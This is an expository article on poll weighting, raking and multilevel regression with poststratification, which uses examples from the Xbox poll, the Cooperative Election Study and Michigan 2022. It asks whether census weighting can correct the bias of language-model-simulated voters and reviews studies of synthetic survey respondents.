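# Can census poststratification correct political bias in simulated electorates?

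## What poststratification corrects and what it assumes

An opinion poll estimates what a population thinks from the answers of a small part of it, and the people who answer seldom resemble the whole. If pensioners pick up the phone more readily than students, a plain average of the answers gives pensioners too much weight. Response rates are now below 10% even for the most careful American telephone surveys, according to Simmons and Hare's *Large Language Models as Subpopulation Representative Models* (2023). The National Research Council's *Nonresponse in Social Science Surveys* (2013) explains that the bias depends both on how many people fail to answer and on how far they differ from those who do, so a low response rate does not by itself make a poll wrong.

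Poststratification is the standard correction for an unrepresentative sample. A pollster divides the population into cells, groups defined by a combination of traits, such as women aged 30 to 39 who have a degree and live in a given province. The pollster estimates opinion within each cell, then averages the estimates, weighting each by its cell's known share of the population.

Researchers and firms now want to use the same census tables on simulated electorates. They write descriptions of fictitious voters, match the group's makeup to the census, and have a language model (the type of AI behind chatbots) cast each voter's ballot. When such an electorate leans too far to one side, the pollsters' weights are an obvious thing to try, but whether they can help depends on where the error comes from.

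### Cells, frames and raking

Poststratification needs a table of all the cells with their population counts, called a poststratification frame. The online tutorial *Introduction to MRP* builds one for the United States from the American Community Survey, a large yearly survey by the Census Bureau. Fifty states, six age bands, two sexes, four ethnic groups and five levels of education give 12,000 cells. The first row is for the 23,948 white men in Alabama aged 18 to 29 who did not finish high school.

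Only traits that appear in both the poll and the census can define a cell. The American census doesn't record religion or party, and the French census doesn't record ethnicity. The lack of party data is a problem for political pollsters. They can add party to the frame from another, usually smaller, survey, but they then depend on that survey being accurate.

Poststratification weights each respondent by their cell's share of the population, taken from the frame, divided by its share of the sample. A group that makes up 5% of the country and 2% of the poll therefore gets a weight of 2.5. Gelman (2007), in *Struggles with Survey Weighting and Regression Modeling*, stresses that this weight is not an attribute of the respondent, because it also depends on who else is in the sample. In seven identically designed polls that CBS ran in the week before the 1988 presidential election, the weight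 for men relative to women ranged from 1.10 to 1.27 because the samples contained different proportions of men.

Sometimes the pollster knows the population totals for each trait but not for every combination of traits. Gelman had this problem with a survey of New York City families. His benchmark was a government survey that reached about 2,000 city residents a year, enough to estimate the number of white women reliably but too few to do the same for married white women aged 30 to 45 without a high school education. The usual solution is raking, which adjusts the weights until each trait's total matches the population, without matching every combination. Raking scales the weights to fit the totals for sex, then scales them again to fit the totals for age, which disturbs the fit for sex a little, and repeats these steps until the weights stop changing.

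Raking can miss large errors in how variables combine. Suppose a population divides evenly into young women, young men, older women and older men, but a sample of 100 people contains 40, 10, 10 and 40 of them, respectively. Half the sample is female and half is young, as in the population, so raking on sex and age changes nothing, even though young women make up 40% of the sample and 25% of the population. Full cell weighting would correct the imbalance. Korean election polls may use either method for sex, age and region, as Song and Hong note in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026).

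### Multilevel regression and poststratification

Full cell weighting needs respondents in every cell, because an empty cell has no average to weight. The tutorial divides a sample of 5,000 people into 12,000 cells, so at least 7,000 cells are empty and many others contain only one person. Coarser cells avoid the problem but group together people who think differently.

Multilevel regression and poststratification, or MRP, gets around this by estimating opinion in every cell with a statistical model. Gelman and Little (1997), in *Postratification into many categories using hierarchical logistic regression*, built the model and applied it to American pre-election polls, with states among the traits that defined the cells. Park, Gelman and Bafumi (2004), in *Bayesian Multilevel Estimation with Poststratification*, then tested the method on polls from the 1988 and 1992 presidential campaigns.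 They divided the population into 3,200 cells, with 64 demographic categories in each of 50 states, and compared the estimates with the actual state results. The method did better than the models that political scientists commonly used at the time. They saw its main use as estimating state-level opinion on issues, where there is no election result to check the estimates against, rather than forecasting elections.

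MRP has two steps. The first is a multilevel logistic regression, and a small version looks like this:

logit(π) = α + β·female + u(age) + v(state)

Here π is the probability that a person in a given cell supports the candidate. The logit, ln(π/(1 − π)), maps probabilities onto the whole number line, so the effects can be added together while π stays between 0 and 1. The constant α sets the general level, β is the difference between women and men, each age band has its own adjustment, u, and each state has its own, v. Without the state term, this is the model that Kim (2026) fits to Korean survey data in *Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates*.

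The regression is multilevel because of how it treats u and v. It assumes that the state adjustments come from a common bell curve, whose width it estimates from the data, whereas an ordinary regression would estimate each state's adjustment from that state's respondents alone. This effect, called partial pooling, moves a state with few respondents towards the average of the others and leaves a state with many respondents close to its own result.

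The tutorial shows why this matters with a question on whether employers may decline to cover abortion in their insurance plans. Suppose the poll reached only ten Hispanic respondents and none of them agreed. An ordinary logistic regression would conclude that no Hispanic person in the country agrees, with a coefficient of minus infinity. Gelman gives a formula, for a simplified model, that shows what partial pooling does instead:

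cell estimate = w × (the cell's own average) + (1 − w) × (the overall average)

w = (n/σ²) / (n/σ² + 1/τ²)

In the second line, n is the number of respondents in the cell, σ² is the variance of answers within cells and τ² is the variance of opinion between cells. For an evenly split yes-or-no question, σ² is 0.25. If cells typically differ from one another by 10 percentage points, τ² is 0.01 and the weight w is n/(n + 25). Ten respondents then get a weight of 0.29. If none of them agrees and the overall average is 43%, the estimate for the cell is about 31%. A thousand respondents with the same answers would lower it to 1%, and an empty cell would take the overall average.

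Practical models improve on the plain average by adding facts about each state, such as its region and its vote in the last election. They can then estimate a result for Wyoming from similar states, even if the poll reached nobody there.

The second step is poststratification, as before. The pollster multiplies each cell's estimate by the cell's population count, adds up the products and divides by the total population. The same calculation using only one state's cells gives an estimate for that state.

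MRP changes little when the sample already resembles the population. In the tutorial's random sample of 5,000 people, 43.1% would let employers decline coverage. The MRP estimate is 43.3%, and the figure in the full survey of almost 60,000 people, from which the sample was drawn, is 43.4%. MRP matters more when the sample is skewed. In a sample of 5,000 deliberately tilted towards men, older people and Republican states, the MRP estimates are much closer to the full survey than the raw estimates are, though they correct the skew only partly.

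### From voter types to personas

Dividing an electorate into types is older than MRP. In the 1960 presidential race, the Kennedy campaign used a program that a journalist called the "People Machine". According to Simmons and Hare, it pooled survey answers from real people and sorted American voters into 480 types, such as lower-income Protestant women in the rural Midwest. The Simulmatics Corporation, which built the program, could then estimate how each type would react if, for instance, Kennedy took a stronger line on civil rights.

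A persona is a description of a real or fictitious person that a researcher gives to a language model, which then answers as that person. One prompt from the survey firm Verasight describes a 61-year-old white woman in Florida with a bachelor's degree, an income between $50,000 and $75,000 and moderate politics, and then asks whether she approves of Donald Trump's performance as president. The persona and the model's answers together make a synthetic respondent. Synthetic respondents appeal to researchers whose surveys have no respondents in some cells of the census table, because a researcher can create as many as each cell requires.

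### Composition error and response error

Two different things can go wrong in a poll or a simulation, and a little algebra separates them. Write p for a cell's share of the population and q for its share of the sample, whether the sample consists of people or of personas. Write y for the true average opinion in the cell, such as the fraction who support a candidate, and m for the average of the recorded answers. The unweighted estimate is Σqm and the truth is Σpy, with both sums running over all the cells. Take the difference, then add and subtract Σpm:

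error = Σqm − Σpy = (Σqm − Σpm) + (Σpm − Σpy)

Collecting terms gives

error = Σ(q − p)m + Σp(m − y)

The sum Σ(q − p)m is composition error, the part caused by wrong cell shares. The sum Σp(m − y) is response error, the part caused by differences between the recorded answers in a cell and the answers of the real people in it.

Poststratification replaces q with p. Composition error then becomes exactly zero. Response error does not contain q, so it stays as it was.

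Survey statisticians have long known this. Thomsen (1973), in *A Note on the Efficiency of Weighting Subclass Means*, divided the error into the same two parts, composition error and response error, and found that weighting removes only the first. He called composition error the bias due to different response rates, because in a random sample a group's share is wrong only if the group responds more or less often than others. This error is zero if all groups give the same average answer, however unbalanced the sample. In his setting, a group's response error is the fraction of its members who did not respond, multiplied by the difference in opinion between those who responded and those who did not.

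Another split, Σ(q − p)y + Σq(m − y), gives the same total. Thomsen's version is more useful here because its response error is exactly the error that remains after census weighting.

Response errors in different groups can also cancel out in the overall estimate. If support for a candidate is 40% in one half of a population and 60% in the other, but the recorded answers are 20% and 80%, the overall estimate is still a correct 50%. The estimate for each group is wrong by 20 points, and the estimate for any state where one group predominates is also wrong.

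### Why pollsters can often neglect response error

Weighting a human poll makes sense only if response error is already small. The assumption that makes it small is ignorability, which means that within a cell, people who answered do not differ in opinion from people who did not. Gelman describes this as simple random sampling within cells. Young men may answer half as often as older women, but the young men who do answer must be a random sample of all young men. If they are, and they report their views honestly, m differs from y only by chance, and response error is near zero.

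The tutorial's tilted sample satisfied this assumption by construction, because a person's chance of selection depended only on age, sex, ethnicity and the politics of their state, and the model included all four. Real nonresponse may not satisfy it. Sverchkov, of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, writes in *Testing Bias of Mean Estimates Due to Not Missing at Random Nonresponse* that the assumption fails in many practical situations, because the probability of responding often depends on what the survey measures, even among people with the same known traits.

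Weighting helped greatly in one of Thomsen's two Norwegian examples and little in the other. In a 1967 survey of household spending, people living alone made up about 17% of households. Only 57% of them took part, compared with 83% of larger households, and they spent 2,436 kroner on food, compared with 6,971 for larger households. Underrepresenting people who lived alone made the raw average about 215 kroner too high, an error more than four times the survey's standard error. Splitting the larger households by size raised the detectable error from household composition to 296 kroner with three groups and 326 with four, and weighting could remove all of this detectable error.

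Thomsen's other example was turnout in the Norwegian election survey of 1969. Recorded turnout was 81% among people aged 20 to 24 and 89% among people aged 25 to 75, but the two groups answered the survey at nearly the same rate, 86% and 90%, so composition error was only 0.03 percentage points. Thomsen also expected a response error that weighting by age could not correct, with respondents more likely to have voted than nonrespondents of the same age. Korean work suggests a similar limit. Song and Hong cite a 2014 simulation of election polls in which weighting by region, sex and age group barely reduced the systematic bias.

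Ignorability is a reasonable assumption for people, though it is true for some questions and traits and false for others. It doesn't apply to personas, because it concerns which people in a cell end up in the sample, and a sample of personas contains none of those people. If a researcher draws personas at random within each cell, their average will represent the personas in that cell. Whether it represents the people depends on how the language model turns a description into a vote. Song and Hong therefore treat a demographic match as necessary but not sufficient, because even with exact composition, the estimates stay biased if answers within cells differ from those of the real population.

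### An example with two groups

Suppose a population has two groups of equal size. A candidate has the support of 40% of the first group and 60% of the second, so true support is 50%. The table shows four ways of estimating it, with errors in percentage points.

| Sample | Group shares | Recorded support | Estimate | Composition error | Response error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, unweighted | 80 / 20 | 40% / 60% | 44% | −6 | 0 |
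| People, weighted to the census | 50 / 50 | 40% / 60% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Personas matched to the census | 50 / 50 | 55% / 75% | 65% | 0 | +15 |
| Personas, mismatched | 80 / 20 | 55% / 75% | 59% | −6 | +15 |

The human poll reached far too many people from the first group, but those it reached were typical of their group. Its estimate of 44% is off only because the sample has the groups in the wrong proportions, and weighting brings it to 50%.

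Because the matched personas already have the right shares, the census weights all equal 1 and the estimate stays at 65%. Other weights would do little better. An average with non-negative weights lies between the lowest and highest cells, so even dropping the second group entirely would give 55%. Reaching 50% would require counting the first group as 125% of the electorate and the second as minus 25%. Partial pooling doesn't help either, because it pulls both groups towards their average, which is 65%. A researcher could subtract the 15 points directly, but would need human answers to know how many points to subtract.

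These personas would look convincing in a test that checked only how much more the second group favours the candidate, because the gap between the groups is 20 points, as in the real population.

With the mismatched personas, census weighting makes the estimate worse. The surplus of the first group lowers the estimate by 6 points (the composition error), and the model's lean raises it by 15 (the response error), so the unweighted result of 59% is 9 points too high. Weighting removes only the composition error, which leaves the estimate 15 points too high. Thomsen showed that, in general, weighting never increases the total error if the two errors have the same sign. If they have opposite signs, weighting reduces the total error only when the composition error is more than twice the size of the response error.

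Weights can remove some response error, but only if finer cells first turn it into composition error. This happened with the Norwegian households, and it can happen with personas. Suppose the first group really consists of 40% progressives, who all support the candidate, and 60% conservatives, who all oppose the candidate. A collection of personas might match the census on age, sex and province and still contain 55% progressives in this group, because the census doesn't record political leaning. The model could then answer correctly for every persona, and the estimated support in the group would still be 55%. Adding political leaning to the cells and weighting progressives back to 40% would correct this, provided that a human survey supplied the true shares.

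But the same 55% can also arise when the personas include the correct share of progressives, 40%, and the model has a quarter of the conservatives vote for the candidate. Weighting on political leaning then leaves the figure at 55%, because the shares were already correct.

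## Two human surveys: the 2012 Xbox poll and the 2024 Cooperative Election Study

Two American election surveys give an idea of how well weighting works on answers from real people. The 2012 Xbox poll reached hardly any women, but MRP still brought its estimate to within a percentage point of the presidential result. Although the 2024 Cooperative Election Study matched its sample to the census person by person, it had too few Trump voters in every state.

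### The Xbox poll

David Rothschild of Microsoft Research ran a daily poll on the company's Xbox games console during the last 45 days of the 2012 campaign. Users received no invitation and had to find the poll on the console's home page. Once a day they could say whether they would vote for Barack Obama or Mitt Romney if the election were that day. On their first visit they also gave their sex, race, age, education, state, party, political ideology and 2008 vote. *Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls*, by Wang, Rothschild and colleagues, reports 750,148 interviews with 345,858 people.

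Men made up 93% of the Xbox respondents but only 47% of the electorate. Those aged 18 to 29 made up 65% of the sample and 19% of the electorate. The raw answers pointed to a Romney landslide, but Obama won with 52% of the two-party vote. The large sample did not prevent this error. The magazine *Literary Digest* had the same problem in 1936, when more than two million people returned its mail-in survey, most of them subscribers or owners of cars and telephones. It forecast a landslide for Alf Landon, who carried only Maine and Vermont.

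Wang and colleagues corrected the Xbox answers with MRP. They crossed all eight traits to make 2 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 51 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 176,256 cells. The 51 is the fifty states plus the District of Columbia, and the last three numbers are for party, ideology and 2008 vote. One multilevel regression estimated the chance that a person in each cell supported either of the main candidates. A second estimated the chance that a person who supported one of them preferred Obama to Romney. Both regressions also included how each person's state had voted in 2008.

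The census does not record party or past vote, so Wang and colleagues took the cell shares from the 2008 exit polls, which interviewed 101,638 people leaving polling stations. There were more cells than interviewees, so the poststratification frame was itself an estimate, and it was four years out of date. They chose the 2008 polls over the 2012 exit poll because a pollster could have used them before the 2012 election.

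The table compares their estimates for the day before the election with the results and with the 2012 exit poll.

| Estimate of Obama's two-party support | Benchmark | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Whole country | Election result | 0.6 |
| Fifty states and the District of Columbia | Election results | 2.5 (mean), 1.8 (median) |
| Groups with one trait, such as women | 2012 exit poll | 1.5 (median) |
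| Groups with two traits, such as women aged 65 and over | 2012 exit poll | 2.4 (median) |

Few Xbox users are women aged 65 or over, but the estimate for that group was 49.5%, close to the exit poll's 48.5%. The estimates for some larger groups were less accurate. For white moderates, the estimate was 7 points too high.

The exit poll has errors of its own, and a national error of 0.6 points in one election could be partly luck, though the accuracy across 51 separate races is harder to attribute to luck. Goel (2013) also acknowledges in *Forecasting Elections with Dirty Data* that he and his co-authors analysed the data after the election, so these were not strictly forecasts.

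### Why the correction worked

Almost all the error in the Xbox sample came from its composition. Its respondents were real voters, so a retired woman who said she would vote for Romney was evidence about other retired women, even if the poll reached few of them. The sample was also big enough for its small groups to be useful. *The Mythical Swing Voter* (Gelman, Goel and colleagues, 2016) used the 83,283 respondents who joined before the first presidential debate. More than 5,000 of them were women, about ten times as many as in an ordinary telephone poll of 1,000 people.

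The other reason is that the cells included party, ideology and past vote. To test how much this mattered, Gelman and colleagues first ran MRP using only age, sex, race, education and state. The adjusted poll then behaved much like the ordinary media polls of the time, in which Obama's support fell steeply after the first debate on October 3. Commentators took this to mean that voters had changed their minds.

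But the mix of respondents had changed too. For two weeks after the debate, Democrats were much less likely than Republicans to take the Xbox poll, even among people of the same age, sex, race, education and state. Telephone polls by the Pew Research Center show a similar pattern. In mid-September Obama led Romney by 51% to 42%, and in early October the two were level at 46%. Over the same period the share of respondents who said they had voted for Obama in 2008 fell from 47% to 42%, while the share who recalled voting for his opponent, John McCain, rose from 32% to 37%. The Pew figures alone can't show whether the mix of respondents changed, because each poll interviewed different people and some might have revised their account of 2008 to fit their new preference. Xbox respondents had stated their party and past vote once, on joining, so later changes in preference couldn't affect those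 answers. When Gelman and colleagues added them to the cells, most of the swing disappeared.

Ignorability failed within the demographic cells but approximately held within the political ones. After the debate, the cell of white male graduates in California aged 30 to 44 contained too many Republicans, and reweighting the whole cell could not correct that. Splitting the cell by party turned this response error into a composition error, which could then be removed using party shares from the exit poll.

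The choice of traits to adjust for may matter more than the choice of adjustment method. Gelman, Goel and colleagues, in *High-Frequency Polling with Non-Representative Data*, also raked the Xbox sample to the 2008 electorate on demographics, party and past vote. The raked estimates seemed too high for Obama but were far more plausible than the raw ones. Pew Research Center's *Comparing MRP to raking for online opt-in polls* similarly reports that, in the centre's own work on online surveys, adding political variables to demographics improved accuracy.

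### When MRP has weak predictors

The Xbox poll had hundreds of thousands of respondents and asked a question whose answers party and past vote predict very well. Most surveys have neither advantage. Buttice and Highton (2013), in *How Does Multilevel Regression and Poststratification Perform with Conventional National Surveys?*, tested MRP on 89 policy questions, each answered by at least 25,000 Americans. They treated everyone who answered a question as the population, so they knew the true opinion in each state. Then they drew 1,500 people at random, estimated opinion in every state with MRP, and repeated this 200 times for each question.

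The quality of the estimates varied widely between questions. The average correlation between estimated and true state opinion ranged from 0.09 to 0.91 across questions, with a median of 0.56. A correlation of 1 would mean that MRP had reproduced the differences between states perfectly, up to scale. The correlation averaged 0.81 for questions on abortion, gay rights and stem-cell research, and 0.51 for the rest.

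How well the model's state-level predictors, here presidential vote and the share of religious conservatives, predicted a state's opinion on the question and how much more opinion varied between states than within them explained most of the variation. Age, sex, race and education made little difference to the accuracy of the state estimates. Buttice and Highton confirmed this with invented populations. When the state-level predictors were weak and the states were similar, the average correlation was 0.17. Strengthening only the predictors raised it to 0.66, increasing only the differences between states raised it to 0.61, and doing both raised it to 0.87.

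A national sample of 1,500 includes fewer than twenty people from each of about half the states, so after partial pooling the estimates for those states depend mainly on the state-level predictors. If the predictors are uninformative, the estimated differences between states are mostly guesswork. Buttice and Highton drew their samples at random, so selection bias can't explain these failures.

MRP still usually beat averaging each state's respondents. Larger samples also helped, with the average correlation rising from 0.58 to 0.75 when the sample grew from 1,500 to 10,000. However, a researcher with a single survey cannot reliably measure how strong the state-level predictors are. Presidential elections are a favourable case because a state's last result is usually a good guide to its next one. Estimating votes well is therefore weak evidence that the same model will work for other questions,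 such as opinion on taxes.

### The Cooperative Election Study

The Cooperative Election Study, or CES, is a large academic survey of American adults. The 2024 survey included 60,000 people, with interviews in September and October and again after the election. Its designers try to get the sample's composition right from the start through sample matching. They draw a list of adults from the American Community Survey, then look for the person most similar to each one in the pool of volunteers that the polling firm YouGov maintains. They measure similarity by adding up the differences in traits such as sex and race. The result resembles a persona collection matched to the census, except that real people answer the questions.

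*The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (Chooi, 2026) compared this matched sample, unweighted, with the official results. The sample understated Trump's support in every state. The root-mean-square error across states, an average that counts large misses more heavily, was 13 percentage points for Trump and 5 for Kamala Harris.

These errors come from unweighted responses, whereas pollsters weight the polls they publish. An average of 25 published polls had Harris ahead by 1.6 points, and Trump won by 1.5. The raw CES shares also count the 13.2% of respondents who chose another candidate, would not vote or were unsure, which lowers the shares of both main candidates. But restricting the sample to likely voters reduced the error in Trump's share only to 11 points, and using confirmed voters gave 12. Even when Chooi counted everyone who was unsure as a Trump voter, the estimate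 of Trump's support was too low in every state.

Matching is limited by the available pool of volunteers, so some of the shortfall may come from imperfect matches to the people on the list. Chooi attributes the shortfall to nonresponse, meaning that Trump voters were less likely than other people to end up in the survey, which would violate ignorability.

### Meng's data defect correlation

Chooi measured the bias with a formula from Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*. Give every person in the population two numbers. R is 1 if the person is in the sample and 0 if not, and G is 1 if the person supports Trump and 0 if not. Let f be the fraction of the population in the sample. The sample average of G minus its population average then equals the covariance of R and G divided by f. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, and the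 standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)), so

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here ρ is the correlation between being in the sample and supporting Trump, which Meng calls the data defect correlation. The middle term depends on how much of the population the survey reached. The last term, σ, is the standard deviation of opinion, which is about 0.5 in a close race. In a random sample ρ is zero on average, but it is negative if Trump supporters are less likely to take part.

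Very small correlations can cause large errors. Suppose half the population supports Trump, and 0.95% of his supporters answer polls, compared with 1.05% of everyone else. The correlation is about −0.005, which is roughly what Meng found in the 2016 edition of the CES. With f at 1%, the middle term is 9.95, and the error is −0.005 × 9.95 × 0.5, or about −2.5 percentage points. In 2016, 1% of eligible voters was 2.3 million people. Meng calculated that an estimate based on their answers would be no more accurate than one from a random sample of about 400.

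In the 2024 data, Chooi found an average correlation across states of −0.0044 for Trump among all respondents, and −0.0030 after adjusting for turnout. For Harris, the correlation was close to zero before the adjustment and +0.0013 after it, so among likely voters her supporters were slightly more willing than others to take part, and Trump's were less willing. The 2016 figure for Trump was −0.0045, so the correlation had changed little in eight years, despite a careful matching procedure.

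The CES interviewed 2,503 people in Pennsylvania, about 0.036% of the state's seven million voters, which makes the middle term about 53. The average correlation, though only −0.0044, then implies a shortfall of nearly 12 points for Trump.

The formula also gives an effective sample size, which is the size of a random sample that would have the same typical error. It is at most f/((1 − f)ρ²). The table shows Chooi's results for five states.

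| State | Respondents | Votes in 2024 | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 4,222 | 11,380,105 | 19 |
| California | 4,035 | 15,862,536 | 13 |
| Pennsylvania | 2,503 | 7,034,206 | 18 |
| Wyoming | 88 | 266,353 | 17 |
| Vermont | 85 | 366,389 | 12 |

The effective sample sizes are all similar because the CES reached a similar fraction of voters in each state and the calculation uses one average correlation for the whole country. Texas had almost fifty times as many respondents as Wyoming, but its effective sample size was hardly any larger. Adding interviews would be a very expensive remedy, since Pennsylvania would need around 130,000 to match a random sample of 1,000.

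A related result explains why the bias looks worst in large states. The actual error, divided by the error expected from a random sample of the same size, is ρ√(N − 1), where N is the number of voters. A correlation ρ of −0.0044 makes the error about 2 times the expected size in Wyoming and 18 times in California. The error in percentage points need not be larger in California, but the conventional margin of error is much narrower there, so a pollster who trusted it would be far more confident in an equally inaccurate estimate. Chooi found that the ratio grew with state size for Trump among all respondents and among likely voters, but not for Harris. The pattern was less clear among confirmed voters.

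Meng's formula covers the whole error of an unweighted sample, so it doesn't separate composition error from response error. A weighted version comes closer to doing so:

error = ρ′ × √((1 − f + CV²)/f) × σ

The new correlation, ρ′, is between a person's opinion and their weight, which is zero for anyone outside the sample. CV is the standard deviation of the respondents' weights divided by their mean. If the weights match every cell to the population, the error in this formula is the response error of the previous section. Weighting helps if it reduces the correlation enough to more than offset the error added by uneven weights.

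Both versions hold algebraically for any data, but ρ measures selection only if the recorded answers are true. Meng states this condition explicitly, and Chooi also assumes that respondents told the truth. If some Trump voters had hidden their preference, the calculation would have treated them as missing from the sample. The assumption is tolerable for people in an anonymous online survey but hard to defend for personas, because a language model generates their answers. A correlation computed from their votes would mix the model's errors with any selection errors.

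### What the post-election weights do

The CES has weights that remove most of the bias against Trump. Its designers first weight the matched sample so that its averages for traits such as sex and race, and for combinations of those traits, agree with the American Community Survey. They then poststratify on further variables, including the 2024 presidential vote, and trim the largest weights. Chooi found that with these weights, the error for Trump fell to about the same level as the error for Harris.

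The weighted survey matches the election result because the weights use that result. If too few Trump voters take part, the survey's designers count each of them more heavily. The weights therefore can't help anyone forecast the election, and the match is not evidence that the survey is right about anything else. The weights are useful for other questions, such as opinion on immigration, if ignorability holds within groups that include the vote, meaning that the Trump voters who took part think like those who did not.

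Chooi also tried a correction that a pollster could have used before the election. It uses the average correlation from the 2016 survey, an estimate of f based on 2016 turnout and the number of eligible voters in 2024, and σ from the current poll. The pollster multiplies the three to predict the error, then subtracts it from the raw estimate. This reduced the root-mean-square error for Trump from 13 points to 5, compared with 9 for the post-election weights. It worked well because Trump's correlation in 2024 was almost the same as in 2016. It could make the estimates worse if different people stayed away or the survey changed how it recruits.

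### Calibrating to known results

A pollster can also learn about a survey's errors by comparing responses to one of its questions with official returns. The simplest way to use the official result is the logit shift. It starts with ordinary MRP estimates for, say, every cell in a county. If they add up to the wrong vote share, the pollster adds the same constant, δ, to the logit of every cell's estimate, choosing δ so that the total matches the official result.

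In the previous section's two-group example, true support was 40% and 60%, but the personas gave 55% and 75%, for a total of 65% instead of 50%. Shifting both logits by −0.65 brings the total to 50% and the two groups to 39% and 61%, each about one point from its true value.

The shift assumes that every cell has the same error on the logit scale. Suppose instead that the first group's figure had been correct at 40% and the second group's far too high at 90%. The total would again be 65%, but the shift would move the groups to 21% and 79%. The second group's error would shrink from 30 points to 19, but the first group's would grow from zero to 19. This is why the method tends to work better in small, politically uniform areas than in large, mixed ones.

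Errors on different questions also tend to go together. A survey that finds too few Democratic voters in a county probably finds too little support there for a higher minimum wage, on which there may never be an official count. A joint MRP model of several questions can estimate how strongly they are related. It gives each county an adjustment for each question, as in ordinary MRP, and estimates the correlation r between the adjustments for any two questions. If returns reveal that the first question needs a shift of δ₁, the best guess for the second is

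δ₂ = r × (s₂/s₁) × δ₁

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the county adjustments. If the two questions are unrelated, r is zero and the second estimate stays where it was.

Michigan's 2022 elections make a good test because voters decided on Proposition 3, an abortion rights measure, on the same day they chose a governor and a secretary of state. In a SurveyMonkey poll that autumn, 2,504 people in the state answered all the relevant questions. MRP alone missed the county results for Proposition 3 by 7.0 points on average. Calibrating to the governor's race reduced this to 2.8 points, and adding the race for secretary of state reduced it to 2.4. The second race added little because its errors resembled those of the first.

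Calibration shifts the estimate to match the official result without identifying whether the gap came from missing respondents, an outdated frame or a badly specified model. Extending the correction to other questions assumes that answers are correlated about as strongly among respondents as in the public. The correlations among respondents may be too high, because people who answer surveys tend to be more educated and more interested in politics, and their opinions on different issues are more consistent with one another.

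An election's official returns come too late to help forecast it. Pollsters can instead weight a survey to the result of an earlier election if they ask people how they voted in it, but weighting on recalled vote fails if people misreport that vote. Nuttycombe and Foley argue in *Total Recall Bias* that this happened in polls for the 2026 midterms. They estimate an error of one or two points because some people who voted for Trump in 2024 no longer said they had.

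## Synthetic copies of real survey respondents

Response error in a human poll is mostly hidden because the pollster never sees how the people who refused to take part would have answered. It is much easier to see in a simulation that copies a real survey. For each respondent, researchers write a persona with the same traits, have a language model answer the survey's questions as that persona, and compare each answer with the one the respondent gave. They call the simulated sample a silicon sample, and a persona built from one real person a digital twin.

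The design keeps the makeup of the sample fixed. Give respondent i a survey weight wᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1, and write hᵢ for the person's answer and sᵢ for the copy's. Then

copies' estimate − people's estimate = Σwᵢ(sᵢ − hᵢ)

The synthetic and real samples have the same cells in the same shares, so composition error relative to the survey is zero under any set of weights, and the whole gap between them is response error. But the survey itself may be wrong about the country. The 2024 Cooperative Election Study had too few Trump voters, so perfect copies of its respondents would too.

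### The first silicon samples

Argyle and colleagues introduced the method in *Out of One, Many* (2023). They described respondents to the American National Election Studies (ANES), an academic survey held around presidential elections, in short first-person backstories that gave traits such as race, sex, age, party and ideology. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, then continued each backstory with a vote. The simulated votes correlated with the real ones at 0.90 for 2012, 0.92 for 2016 and 0.94 for 2020.

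Those are high correlations, but the backstories included party and ideology, which predict most Americans' votes without a language model. A correlation is also weak evidence about the overall result, because a model can separate Republicans from Democrats very well and still overestimate one candidate's vote share by several points.

In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) built personas from the demographic and political traits of real respondents to the 2016 and 2020 ANES, and had ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo rate each persona's feelings towards social and political groups. The average ratings were close to the human averages, but the individual ratings varied too little. In regressions of the ratings on the personas' traits, 48% of the coefficients from ChatGPT's answers differed significantly from the human ones, and about a third of those had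 the opposite sign. Small changes in the prompt altered the results, and so did repeating the same prompt three months later.

The coefficients matter here because MRP begins with a regression of this kind. If older personas are less likely to support a candidate whom older people prefer, that error affects the estimate for every cell of older voters. Even if the average is correct in the original sample, it can still be wrong once the weights change.

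### Errors within groups

More recent tests with better models also find larger errors within groups than overall. Researchers at the Pew Research Center compared digital twins with high-quality opinion polls. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that the twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that they also exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some opinions look nearly universal.

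Verasight has measured similar problems. It sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but its design is fair. Morris (2025), in *Your Polls on ChatGPT*, copied 1,500 respondents and weighted the people and the copies identically. For its *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, Verasight wrote a persona for each of 2,000 interviewees and used OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The overall error on common questions was about 4 percentage points. Subgroup errors averaged 10 points and reached 30 for the smallest groups.

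Some of the error for the smallest groups is noise in the human survey. A group of 50 people has a margin of error of about 14 points even if it is a random sample. That noise can't explain the large errors for the biggest political groups. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, by Morris, Leff and Enns, covers four experiments with methods popular in the industry and reports errors of 10 to 14 points for party groups, compared with 6.6 points overall.

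Accuracy also varied by topic. THESEUS, one of the simulations in those experiments, came within 2.1 points of a real poll on Trump's approval and within 1.8 points on which party people would support for Congress, but it was off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Pollsters ask about presidential approval all the time, so a model may have been trained on many published results, and its accuracy there is poor evidence of how it would do on a question nobody has polled. Newer models did not solve the problem, and raising the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 barely helped.

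Adding more personas is unlikely to help much. It reduces the random variation in the simulated answers, but the model's average error in each cell stays the same. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of synthetic respondents using methods from psychological testing, notes that a standard error computed from a synthetic sample does not include the model's bias. With 5,000 personas, the usual formula gives a margin of error of about 1.4 points, even if the estimate is 10 points off.

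### Worse than the average

A persona's traits can contribute little to a model's accuracy. Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, compared three leading language models with a crude method that gives every group the survey's overall average. The comparison used ten American and Canadian surveys on seven topics, from health and crime to values. The models' answers for specific groups were less accurate than the overall average. They were least accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities.

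Compressing the differences between groups could not produce this result on its own. If a group is 10 points above the average and a model puts it 4 points above, the error is 6 points, which is smaller than the 10-point error from using the average. To do worse than the average, a model must more than double the differences, get the overall level wrong or put groups in the wrong order. Ratto found that models compressed differences on some topics and exaggerated them on others, and rarely reproduced which groups differed most.

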